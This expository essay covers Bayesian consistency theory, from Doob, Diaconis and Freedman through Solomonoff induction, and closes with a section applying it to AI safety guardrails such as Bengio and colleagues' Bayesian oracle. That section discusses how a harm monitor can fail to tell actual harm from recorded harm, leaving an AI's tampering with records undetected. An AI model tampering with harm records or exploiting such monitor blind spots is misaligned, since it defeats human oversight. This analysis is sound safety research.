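A subjectivist can reply that these results need not worry a Bayesian whose prior states their sincere beliefs. Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, the founders of this school, held that probabilities are degrees of belief and that there is no objective probability model whose parameter the posterior could miss. By Doob's theorem, even a Bayesian who does believe in a true parameter assigns probability 1 to converging to it. If they worry that the truth lies in the null set where convergence can fail, they give that set positive probability, so the stated prior was not their real one. On this view, replacing a sincere prior with one that converges more widely would misreport the Bayesian's beliefs, including those about future data.

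Diaconis was a subjectivist, and Freedman had once been a Bayesian of the older kind, who believes in a true parameter. They grant that inconsistency on a null set is "an irrelevant nuisance" to anyone who "really has a sharp prior probability distribution", but they doubt that statisticians often have one. A statistician may know roughly how large an important quantity is, find that many priors fit this knowledge, and choose one because it makes the mathematics easy. This choice does no harm in a smooth problem with few dimensions. In high-dimensional problems, they write, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have".

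I find it hard to see what a subjectivist loses by accepting this advice in the case of the die.

 

Someone whose real opinions extend only to the first hundred faces can express them equally well with a consistent prior or an inconsistent one, so choosing the consistent one doesn't misrepresent those opinions. The advice to choose a consistent prior is harder to apply to finite samples. Diaconis and Freedman expected the oscillation in the location problem to also appear in large finite samples, but their theorems concern the limit, and they left the finite case for later work.

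The journal printed Diaconis and Freedman's paper with comments from other statisticians and a reply. In his comment, Andrew Barron blamed the Dirichlet prior, arguing that it is a poor choice because it gives the data an exponentially smaller likelihood than any model of independent draws from one fixed density. In Ferguson's example, the Dirichlet prior's likelihood includes a factor of 1/n! for distinct observations, which shrinks faster than any exponential. A badly wrong density's likelihood typically falls behind the true density's by a factor that is only exponential in n, so it eventually overtakes the Dirichlet prior's.

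### Two arguments for subjectivists

Diaconis and Freedman also tried to show that subjectivists have their own reasons to care about consistency, one of which concerns agreement between people. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two Bayesians agree on which events have probability zero, both are certain that their forecasts will merge as they see the same data, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event tends to zero. Two people with different smooth priors on a coin's bias agree on which events have probability zero. Two people with different Dirichlet priors usually do not, because each is certain that the truth lies in a set to which the other gives probability zero.

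Diaconis and Freedman therefore use a weaker kind of merging. For a die, it means that two Bayesians' forecasts of the next k throws converge to each other, for any fixed k. Under mild continuity conditions, they proved that a Bayesian's prior is consistent at every parameter if and only if a second Bayesian, whatever their prior, is certain that the two sets of forecasts will merge. One direction follows from Doob's theorem. The second Bayesian is certain that their own posterior will converge to the truth, and the first Bayesian's posterior also does so if the first prior is consistent everywhere. The other direction follows from the case where the second Bayesian is certain of one particular distribution. Their forecasts never change, so the first Bayesian's forecasts can merge with them only by converging to that distribution.

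This puts consistency in terms that subjectivists accept, but they need not want it. The second half of the proof relies on a Bayesian who is certain of a single distribution, and a subjectivist may not mind disagreeing forever with such a dogmatist. Lasting disagreement matters more to a scientist who has to persuade others. In the foil example, a colleague who has the right distribution in mind can predict that someone with the foil prior will keep expecting 9s, however long they watch the die together.

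The other argument is practical. Before using a prior, one can invent data, compute the posterior, and ask whether it is an acceptable opinion after seeing such data. The statistician I. J. Good called this the "device of imaginary results" in 1950, and Diaconis and Freedman call it the "what if" method. Someone who tried it on Dalal's prior with data from the three-peaked density would see that the estimate never settles, and would presumably change the prior. However, it is difficult to think of testing the three-peaked density in the first place.

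To help with the search, Diaconis and Freedman calculated the derivative of the posterior with respect to the prior, which measures how much a small change in the prior can change the posterior. Its size is usually the highest likelihood that any parameter gives the data, divided by the average likelihood under the prior. For a single measurement x with error variance 1 and a standard normal prior on the mean, this ratio is 1.4 at x = 0 and 77 at x = 4. At x = 4, moving a thousandth of the prior probability can shift about 7% of the posterior probability. The most revealing data sets to imagine are therefore those with a large ratio. Diaconis and Freedman note that, with priors like the one in the foil example, most data sets from the true distribution have a large ratio.

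### Is it immodest to be certain of converging?

In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) argues that theorems like Doob's are a liability for Bayesianism as an account of rationality, because they make "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory". Belot's learners observe an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s and try to learn whether a hypothesis about the whole sequence is true. They assign probability 1 to converging to the right answer, but those who are open-minded in a certain sense fail to do so for topologically typical sequences.

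Let H be the hypothesis that the sequence contains only finitely many 1s. A Bayesian gives probability 1/2 to endless tosses of a fair coin, which would make H false. The other 1/2 goes to sequences in which the tossing stops after N tosses and only 0s follow, where N has probability 1/((N + 1)(N + 2)). If the hundredth toss is a 1 and a hundred 0s follow, the odds on H are above 10^26 to 1. If the toss after those 0s is a 1, the odds fall to 202 to 1 against. A topologically typical sequence contains infinitely many 1s and also infinitely many runs of 0s that are each as long as everything before them. On such a sequence H is false, but the Bayesian becomes almost certain infinitely often that H is true. The Bayesian gives the set of all such sequences probability zero, because a fair coin eventually stops producing runs of that length.

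A better prior does not always help. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013), also by Belot, is about whether forecasters become calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days to which they give a 70% chance of rain. Every Bayesian forecaster is certain of becoming calibrated but fails to do so on typical sequences. Belot considers this slightly worse than the case of the infinite die, where tail-free priors are consistent everywhere, but sees no special problem in it for a pragmatic statistician.

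How common the conflict is depends on the hypothesis. If H is that at least one 1 will occur, then the first 1 proves H true, and the only sequence without a 1 is topologically negligible. Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Pride and Probability*, identifies several classes of problems for which convergence is topologically typical, and shows that every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which it is not.

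Topological typicality is also a doubtful reason to expect anything. Someone who knows that a coin is fair is certain that the proportion of heads will tend to 1/2, and few people would call that arrogant, yet the sequences on which it does so form a set of first category. The charge of arrogance has more force as a claim about what rationality permits. In *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, Nielsen and Stewart argue that a 2018 reply to Belot by Cisewski and colleagues attacks a version of the charge that uses overly strong conditions, which Belot does not endorse. They compare a better version to de Finetti's argument against making countable additivity compulsory. On such a version, a theory of rationality should not forbid Bayesians to think that they might fail, though they need not expect to.

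Countable additivity is the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events, listed one after another, add up to the probability that one of them happens. The usual proofs of convergence depend on it, and a Bayesian who gives it up can be as humble as they like about whether their beliefs will converge to the truth. In the example with H, such a Bayesian can give every particular value of N probability zero while being certain that N is some whole number. Countable additivity forbids this, since the zeros would have to add up to one. However many tosses this Bayesian has seen, they are certain that N is larger, so both halves of the prior give the data the same probability. H therefore keeps probability 1/2 forever, and the Bayesian knows in advance that they will never find out whether it is true.

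A Bayesian who rejects countable additivity may still be certain of finding the truth. In *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) study almost-uniform convergence, in which the posterior approaches the truth at a common rate outside a set of arbitrarily small probability. A 2021 theorem by Nielsen gave two conditions meant to identify exactly which probability functions have this property when countable additivity is not assumed. Khan and colleagues refuted the theorem with a probability function that satisfies both conditions and converges with probability one, but not almost uniformly. They also proved that some probability functions that violate countable additivity do converge almost uniformly.

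## Solomonoff induction and whether an ideal Bayesian AI must converge

In all of Freedman's and Diaconis's counterexamples, the prior gives the truth probability zero. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting with a prior that gives positive probability to every hypothesis a computer program can express, which avoids this problem for a very wide class of truths. Some researchers regard this method, known as Solomonoff induction, as a model of the ideal learner. Several arguments about AI safety depend on whether such a learner must arrive at the truth.

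### A mixture over programs

The data are a sequence of 0s and 1s, since one can encode other observations that way, and the task is to give a probability for the next digit. A hypothesis μ gives a probability μ(x) to every finite string x. The Solomonoff prior is a weighted mixture of hypotheses:

M(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …

Every weight is positive and the weights sum to at most one, which is possible because there are only countably many programs. After seeing x, the Bayesian assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next digit being a 1.

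Equivalently, M(x) is the probability that a universal computer, which can run any program, produces output beginning with x when fed random bits. A particular program of 20 bits turns up with probability 2^(−20), so if it prints endless 0s, it adds about one in a million to the probability of any string of 0s. Shorter programs count for more, so some people see the prior as a formal version of Occam's razor. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) doubts that simplicity contributes much to the prior's guarantees, because they require only positive weights.

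To "express" μ here, a program must approximate each μ(x) from below, but it need not indicate how close the approximation is. Programs can stop producing output, so the probabilities of x0 and x1 may add up to less than that of x. M is therefore not quite a probability distribution, though one can rescale its forecasts to add up to one.

### The bound in bits

Doob's theorem implies that the hypotheses on which a Bayesian fails to converge to the truth form a set with prior probability zero, so a hypothesis with positive prior weight cannot be among them. A short program can compute the true distribution in Freedman's 1963 example, which is geometric, so the Solomonoff prior gives it positive weight and the failure does not occur. For sequences in which each digit may depend on all the earlier ones, Sterkenburg derives convergence from Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on merging. If some hypothesis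 in the mixture is true, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one.

One can also calculate what it costs not to know the truth in advance. Score each forecast by its log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the digit that came up. A forecast of 1/2 costs one bit, and a forecast of 1/4 costs two. The probabilities of successive digits multiply to give the probability of the whole string, so the total loss on x is −log₂ M(x). The mixture includes the true hypothesis μ with weight w, so M(x) is at least wμ(x). Taking logarithms gives

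−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) − log₂ w.

The extra loss compared with someone who knew μ from the start is therefore at most −log₂ w. For a weight of 2^(−1000), the bound is 1,000 bits, however long the sequence is.

This limits how often the forecasts can be badly wrong. When the true chance of a 1 is 0.7, a forecast of 0.5 has an average log loss 0.119 bits higher than the correct forecast. If the total expected excess is at most 1,000 bits, the expected number of forecasts this low or lower is at most about 8,400. But the bound does not limit when they occur, so some may come after a billion good ones.

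The weights also depend on the choice of universal computer. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) note that changing the computer changes the bound on prediction errors only by a constant. But that constant can be large. If the shortest program for a sequence has more than m bits, nothing guarantees fewer than m errors in the first m predictions.

A Bayesian can predict correctly without identifying the true hypothesis. Suppose a coin is fair, and a Bayesian gives equal prior probability to the hypothesis that it is fair and the hypothesis that the first toss is certain to land heads and all later tosses are fair. If the first toss lands heads, the posterior probability of the false hypothesis rises to 2/3. It stays there forever because the two hypotheses agree about all later tosses, and for the same reason the Bayesian assigns those tosses the correct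 probabilities.

### Computable priors and computable truths

Positive weight protects the Solomonoff prior from inconsistency, and computability alone is not enough to do so. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency*, studied the die with infinitely many faces, using a slightly stricter definition of consistency than usual. They proved that arbitrarily close to any pair of prior and parameter there is another pair in which both are computable and the prior is inconsistent at the parameter. Freedman's result that inconsistency is topologically typical therefore has a computable version too.

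Their version of Doob's theorem shows that such a prior is safe at every parameter that is random relative to it, in a sense defined by the mathematician Claus Schnorr. A parameter is not random if a program can list regions that all contain it, with computable prior probabilities of at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A parameter with positive prior probability is always random, because it cannot lie in a region less probable than itself. But if the prior gives every point probability zero, no computable parameter is random, because a program can list ever smaller regions around it.

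Huttegger and colleagues offer this as an answer to Diaconis and Freedman's question about where Bayes' rule is consistent. If the prior gives no single hypothesis positive probability, their guarantee excludes every truth that anyone could specify exactly. The posterior may still converge to such a truth. For example, 0.7 is not random under a uniform prior on a coin's bias, but the posterior still concentrates around 0.7 if that is the true bias.

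The Solomonoff prior gives every computable truth positive weight, but no program can compute its forecasts. The reason comes from an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence by calculating the predictor's forecast at each step and choosing a next digit to which it gives probability at most 1/2. This sequence is computable, so a program that generates it can predict it perfectly, but the original predictor loses at least one bit on every digit.

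For example, take a Bayesian who treats the digits as tosses of a coin and has a uniform prior on its bias. The first forecast is 1/2, so let the first digit be 0. The Bayesian now assigns probability 1/3 to a 1, so the next digit is 1, which brings the forecast back to 1/2. If ties always go to 0, the sequence is 010101…, and this Bayesian never notices the pattern. One can add the pattern to the prior, but the argument then produces another sequence on which the improved predictor fails.

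Programs can compute approximations that converge to the Solomonoff forecasts, but no program can compute in general how close an approximation is. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. The uncomputable mixture predicts every computable sequence in the long run, but nobody can use it, and Putnam's argument applies again to any computable rule for deciding when an approximation is good enough.

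Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, combines this difficulty with the choice of universal computer. After ten 0s, a prior based on one computer may favour another 0, while a prior based on an odder one favours a 1. Defenders reply that exact Solomonoff priors come to agree as data accumulate. When critics object that nobody can compute these priors, defenders point to computable approximations. Neth objects that defenders cannot rely on both replies, because computable approximations do not always converge on the same predictions.

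Putnam's construction shows how two computable predictors can disagree forever. On the sequence 010101…, a Bayesian who treats the digits as coin tosses keeps making forecasts near 1/2. A second Bayesian, who also gives the alternating pattern some prior probability, soon becomes almost certain of each next digit. Defenders of Solomonoff prediction therefore cannot have both guaranteed agreement and a method that people and machines can use.

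### When the truth is outside the mixture

If the true process is not in the mixture, the bound still limits the mixture's loss relative to each hypothesis it contains, on every sequence, but not relative to the truth. This weaker guarantee can be nearly as good. Suppose a coin's bias is an uncomputable number near 0.7. A computable hypothesis that is off by 0.001 loses about 3.4 bits more than the truth over a million tosses, and the mixture also contains better approximations.

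A model that leaves out the truth can fail much more seriously. Peter Grünwald and John Langford (2004) gave an example in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*. In a simplified version, a Bayesian predicts a yes-or-no label from an infinite list of yes-or-no features. Under each hypothesis, one feature matches the label except for errors at a constant rate. In fact, half the cases are easy, and in those every feature matches. In the hard half, feature 0 matches 60% of the time and the other features are coin tosses. Feature 0 is therefore wrong in 20% of all cases, and each of the others in 25%.

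After 1,000 cases, about one in 2^500 of the other features has matched every label by chance. If the prior weights decline slowly enough along the list, these features contribute roughly 2^(−500) to the probability of the data, ignoring smaller factors. Feature 0, with 200 errors, contributes about 2^(−722). The posterior therefore concentrates on the features that have matched by chance, and when these mislabel later cases, it shifts to others further down the list. The favoured features agree on the easy cases and split evenly on the hard ones, so the Bayesian keeps making errors in about 25% of cases, whereas feature 0 would give 20%. The bound still holds, because the Bayesian's log loss is about 0.5 bits per case, compared with 0.72 for the best single hypothesis.

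In the 1986 location problem, every neighbourhood of the truth had positive prior probability. In this example, none of the hypotheses resembles the truth, because none allows for both easy and hard cases. The example also does not show a failure of the Solomonoff prior, since a program can express the difference between easy and hard cases.

However, the Solomonoff mixture provably fails on some uncomputable sequence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use a 2011 theorem about sequences in which each even-numbered digit copies the digit before it. For some such sequence, the probability the mixture gives the correct copy does not converge to one, although a person would soon see the pattern. The bound allows this because it limits the total loss over all digits, so gains on the odd-numbered digits can offset losses on the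 copies. The mixture does learn the copying rule if one rescales its forecasts to add up to one. Wyeth and Hutter think this remedy is unlikely to extend to rules that involve chance, but the question is open.

### Relying on convergence for AI safety

The case for expecting an ideal Bayesian AI to converge is strong. The bound holds in any number of dimensions and requires only that some program describe the process that generates the data. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes Solomonoff induction as the most data-efficient predictor on average over all computable environments. That average is weighted by the learner's prior, so the result, like Doob's theorem, is relative to that prior. The bound in bits is more reassuring because it applies to each computable hypothesis separately.

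*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses convergence to design a guardrail that blocks an AI's action if the action is too likely to cause harm under a plausible theory of the world. The paper assumes a countable list of theories and positive prior weight on the true one. If the observations are independent and the theories distinct, the posterior converges to the true theory. The paper cites Freedman's papers and Diaconis and Freedman to explain why the proof does not extend to uncountably many theories. In that case, it calls determining for which true theories the posterior converges "a delicate problem".

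The guarantee is weaker when observations depend on one another, as they do for an agent whose actions affect what it sees. For any δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. The guardrail therefore checks every theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all more probable ones. For the checked theories to include the true one with probability 1 − δ, α must be smaller than δ times the true theory's prior.

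Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated agent choosing among ten actions, with 1,024 equally likely reward rules. For a 95% guarantee, α would have to be below 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action. A prior weight of 2^(−1000) on the true theory adds at most 1,000 bits to a predictor's total log loss, but the guardrail would have to account for nearly every theory that the data have not ruled out.

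More data may not help the AI tell the true theory from a false one if both make the same predictions about what it observes. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which the harm variable tracks actual harm with one in which it tracks recorded harm. While the recording works, the odds between the two theories stay at their prior value. The guardrail can still prevent the first act of tampering if it takes both theories into account and the actual-harm theory counts tampering as harm.

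Bengio and colleagues suggest that if the truth is not on the list, the posterior will instead converge to the theories with the lowest relative entropy. Grünwald and Langford's example shows that this can fail when the list is infinite. In their example, feature 0 has the lowest relative entropy, but the posterior moves away from it.

Bengio and others have since developed a design for Scientist AI, which makes predictions but has no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), its answers are averages over all possible theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Nobody can compute such an average exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate it. A theorem about the exact posterior applies to the system only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

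In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require the learning problem to be realizable, meaning that at least one of the system's causal models is correct. They also give every model positive prior probability. They defend this by noting that language, mathematics and code can express every known scientific model. This is a good reason to expect useful approximations, but it does not show that some program describes the world exactly. Sterkenburg finds the corresponding claim about nature hard to evaluate.

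The paper's main safety theorem does not require the posterior to be correct. It bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that is dangerous according to the posterior. If the posterior does not account for a hazard, a predictor that counts as safe may still cause harm. The paper acknowledges that its theorems do not settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. It does not cite Doob, Freedman or Diaconis.

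Demski and Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that realizability fails for any agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent is smaller than its world, so it cannot hold a complete and accurate model of that world. The true universe is therefore not among its hypotheses, which "ruins a number of theoretical guarantees". This objection concerns misspecification, so it would apply even to a Bayesian whose prior was consistent at every truth the prior allowed for.

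The objection can be made precise for AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI uses a universal prior over environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The prior covers only environments that programs can express, and no program can express AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the world contains a second AIXI, the true environment is outside the first one's hypothesis class.

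Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that also predicts its own actions, which fall outside its class for the same reason. The copying example arises because they treat these actions as if an adversary had chosen them. They do not know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself. They favour a remedy from earlier work, which uses a device called a reflective oracle to enlarge the class so that it includes the agent, making the problem realizable again. Their paper cites Blackwell and Dubins but not Diaconis and Freedman.

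An agent can also keep a disastrous false belief even when its prior gives the truth positive weight and its forecasts are accurate. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior for AIXI that gives high weight to the hypothesis that any departure from a certain policy brings zero reward forever. As long as AIXI follows the policy, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary universal mixture, so its posterior probability never changes.

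Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and AIXI expects more than 0.1 from following the policy. In Leike and Hutter's construction, it can then be about 91% sure that departing from the policy would be ruinous, so it expects less than 0.1 from departing. It therefore never departs or learns that it was wrong. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but not necessarily those of the actions it avoids. A rule that forces it to explore can correct the belief, but AIXI would then have to try an action that it is about 91% sure would be ruinous.
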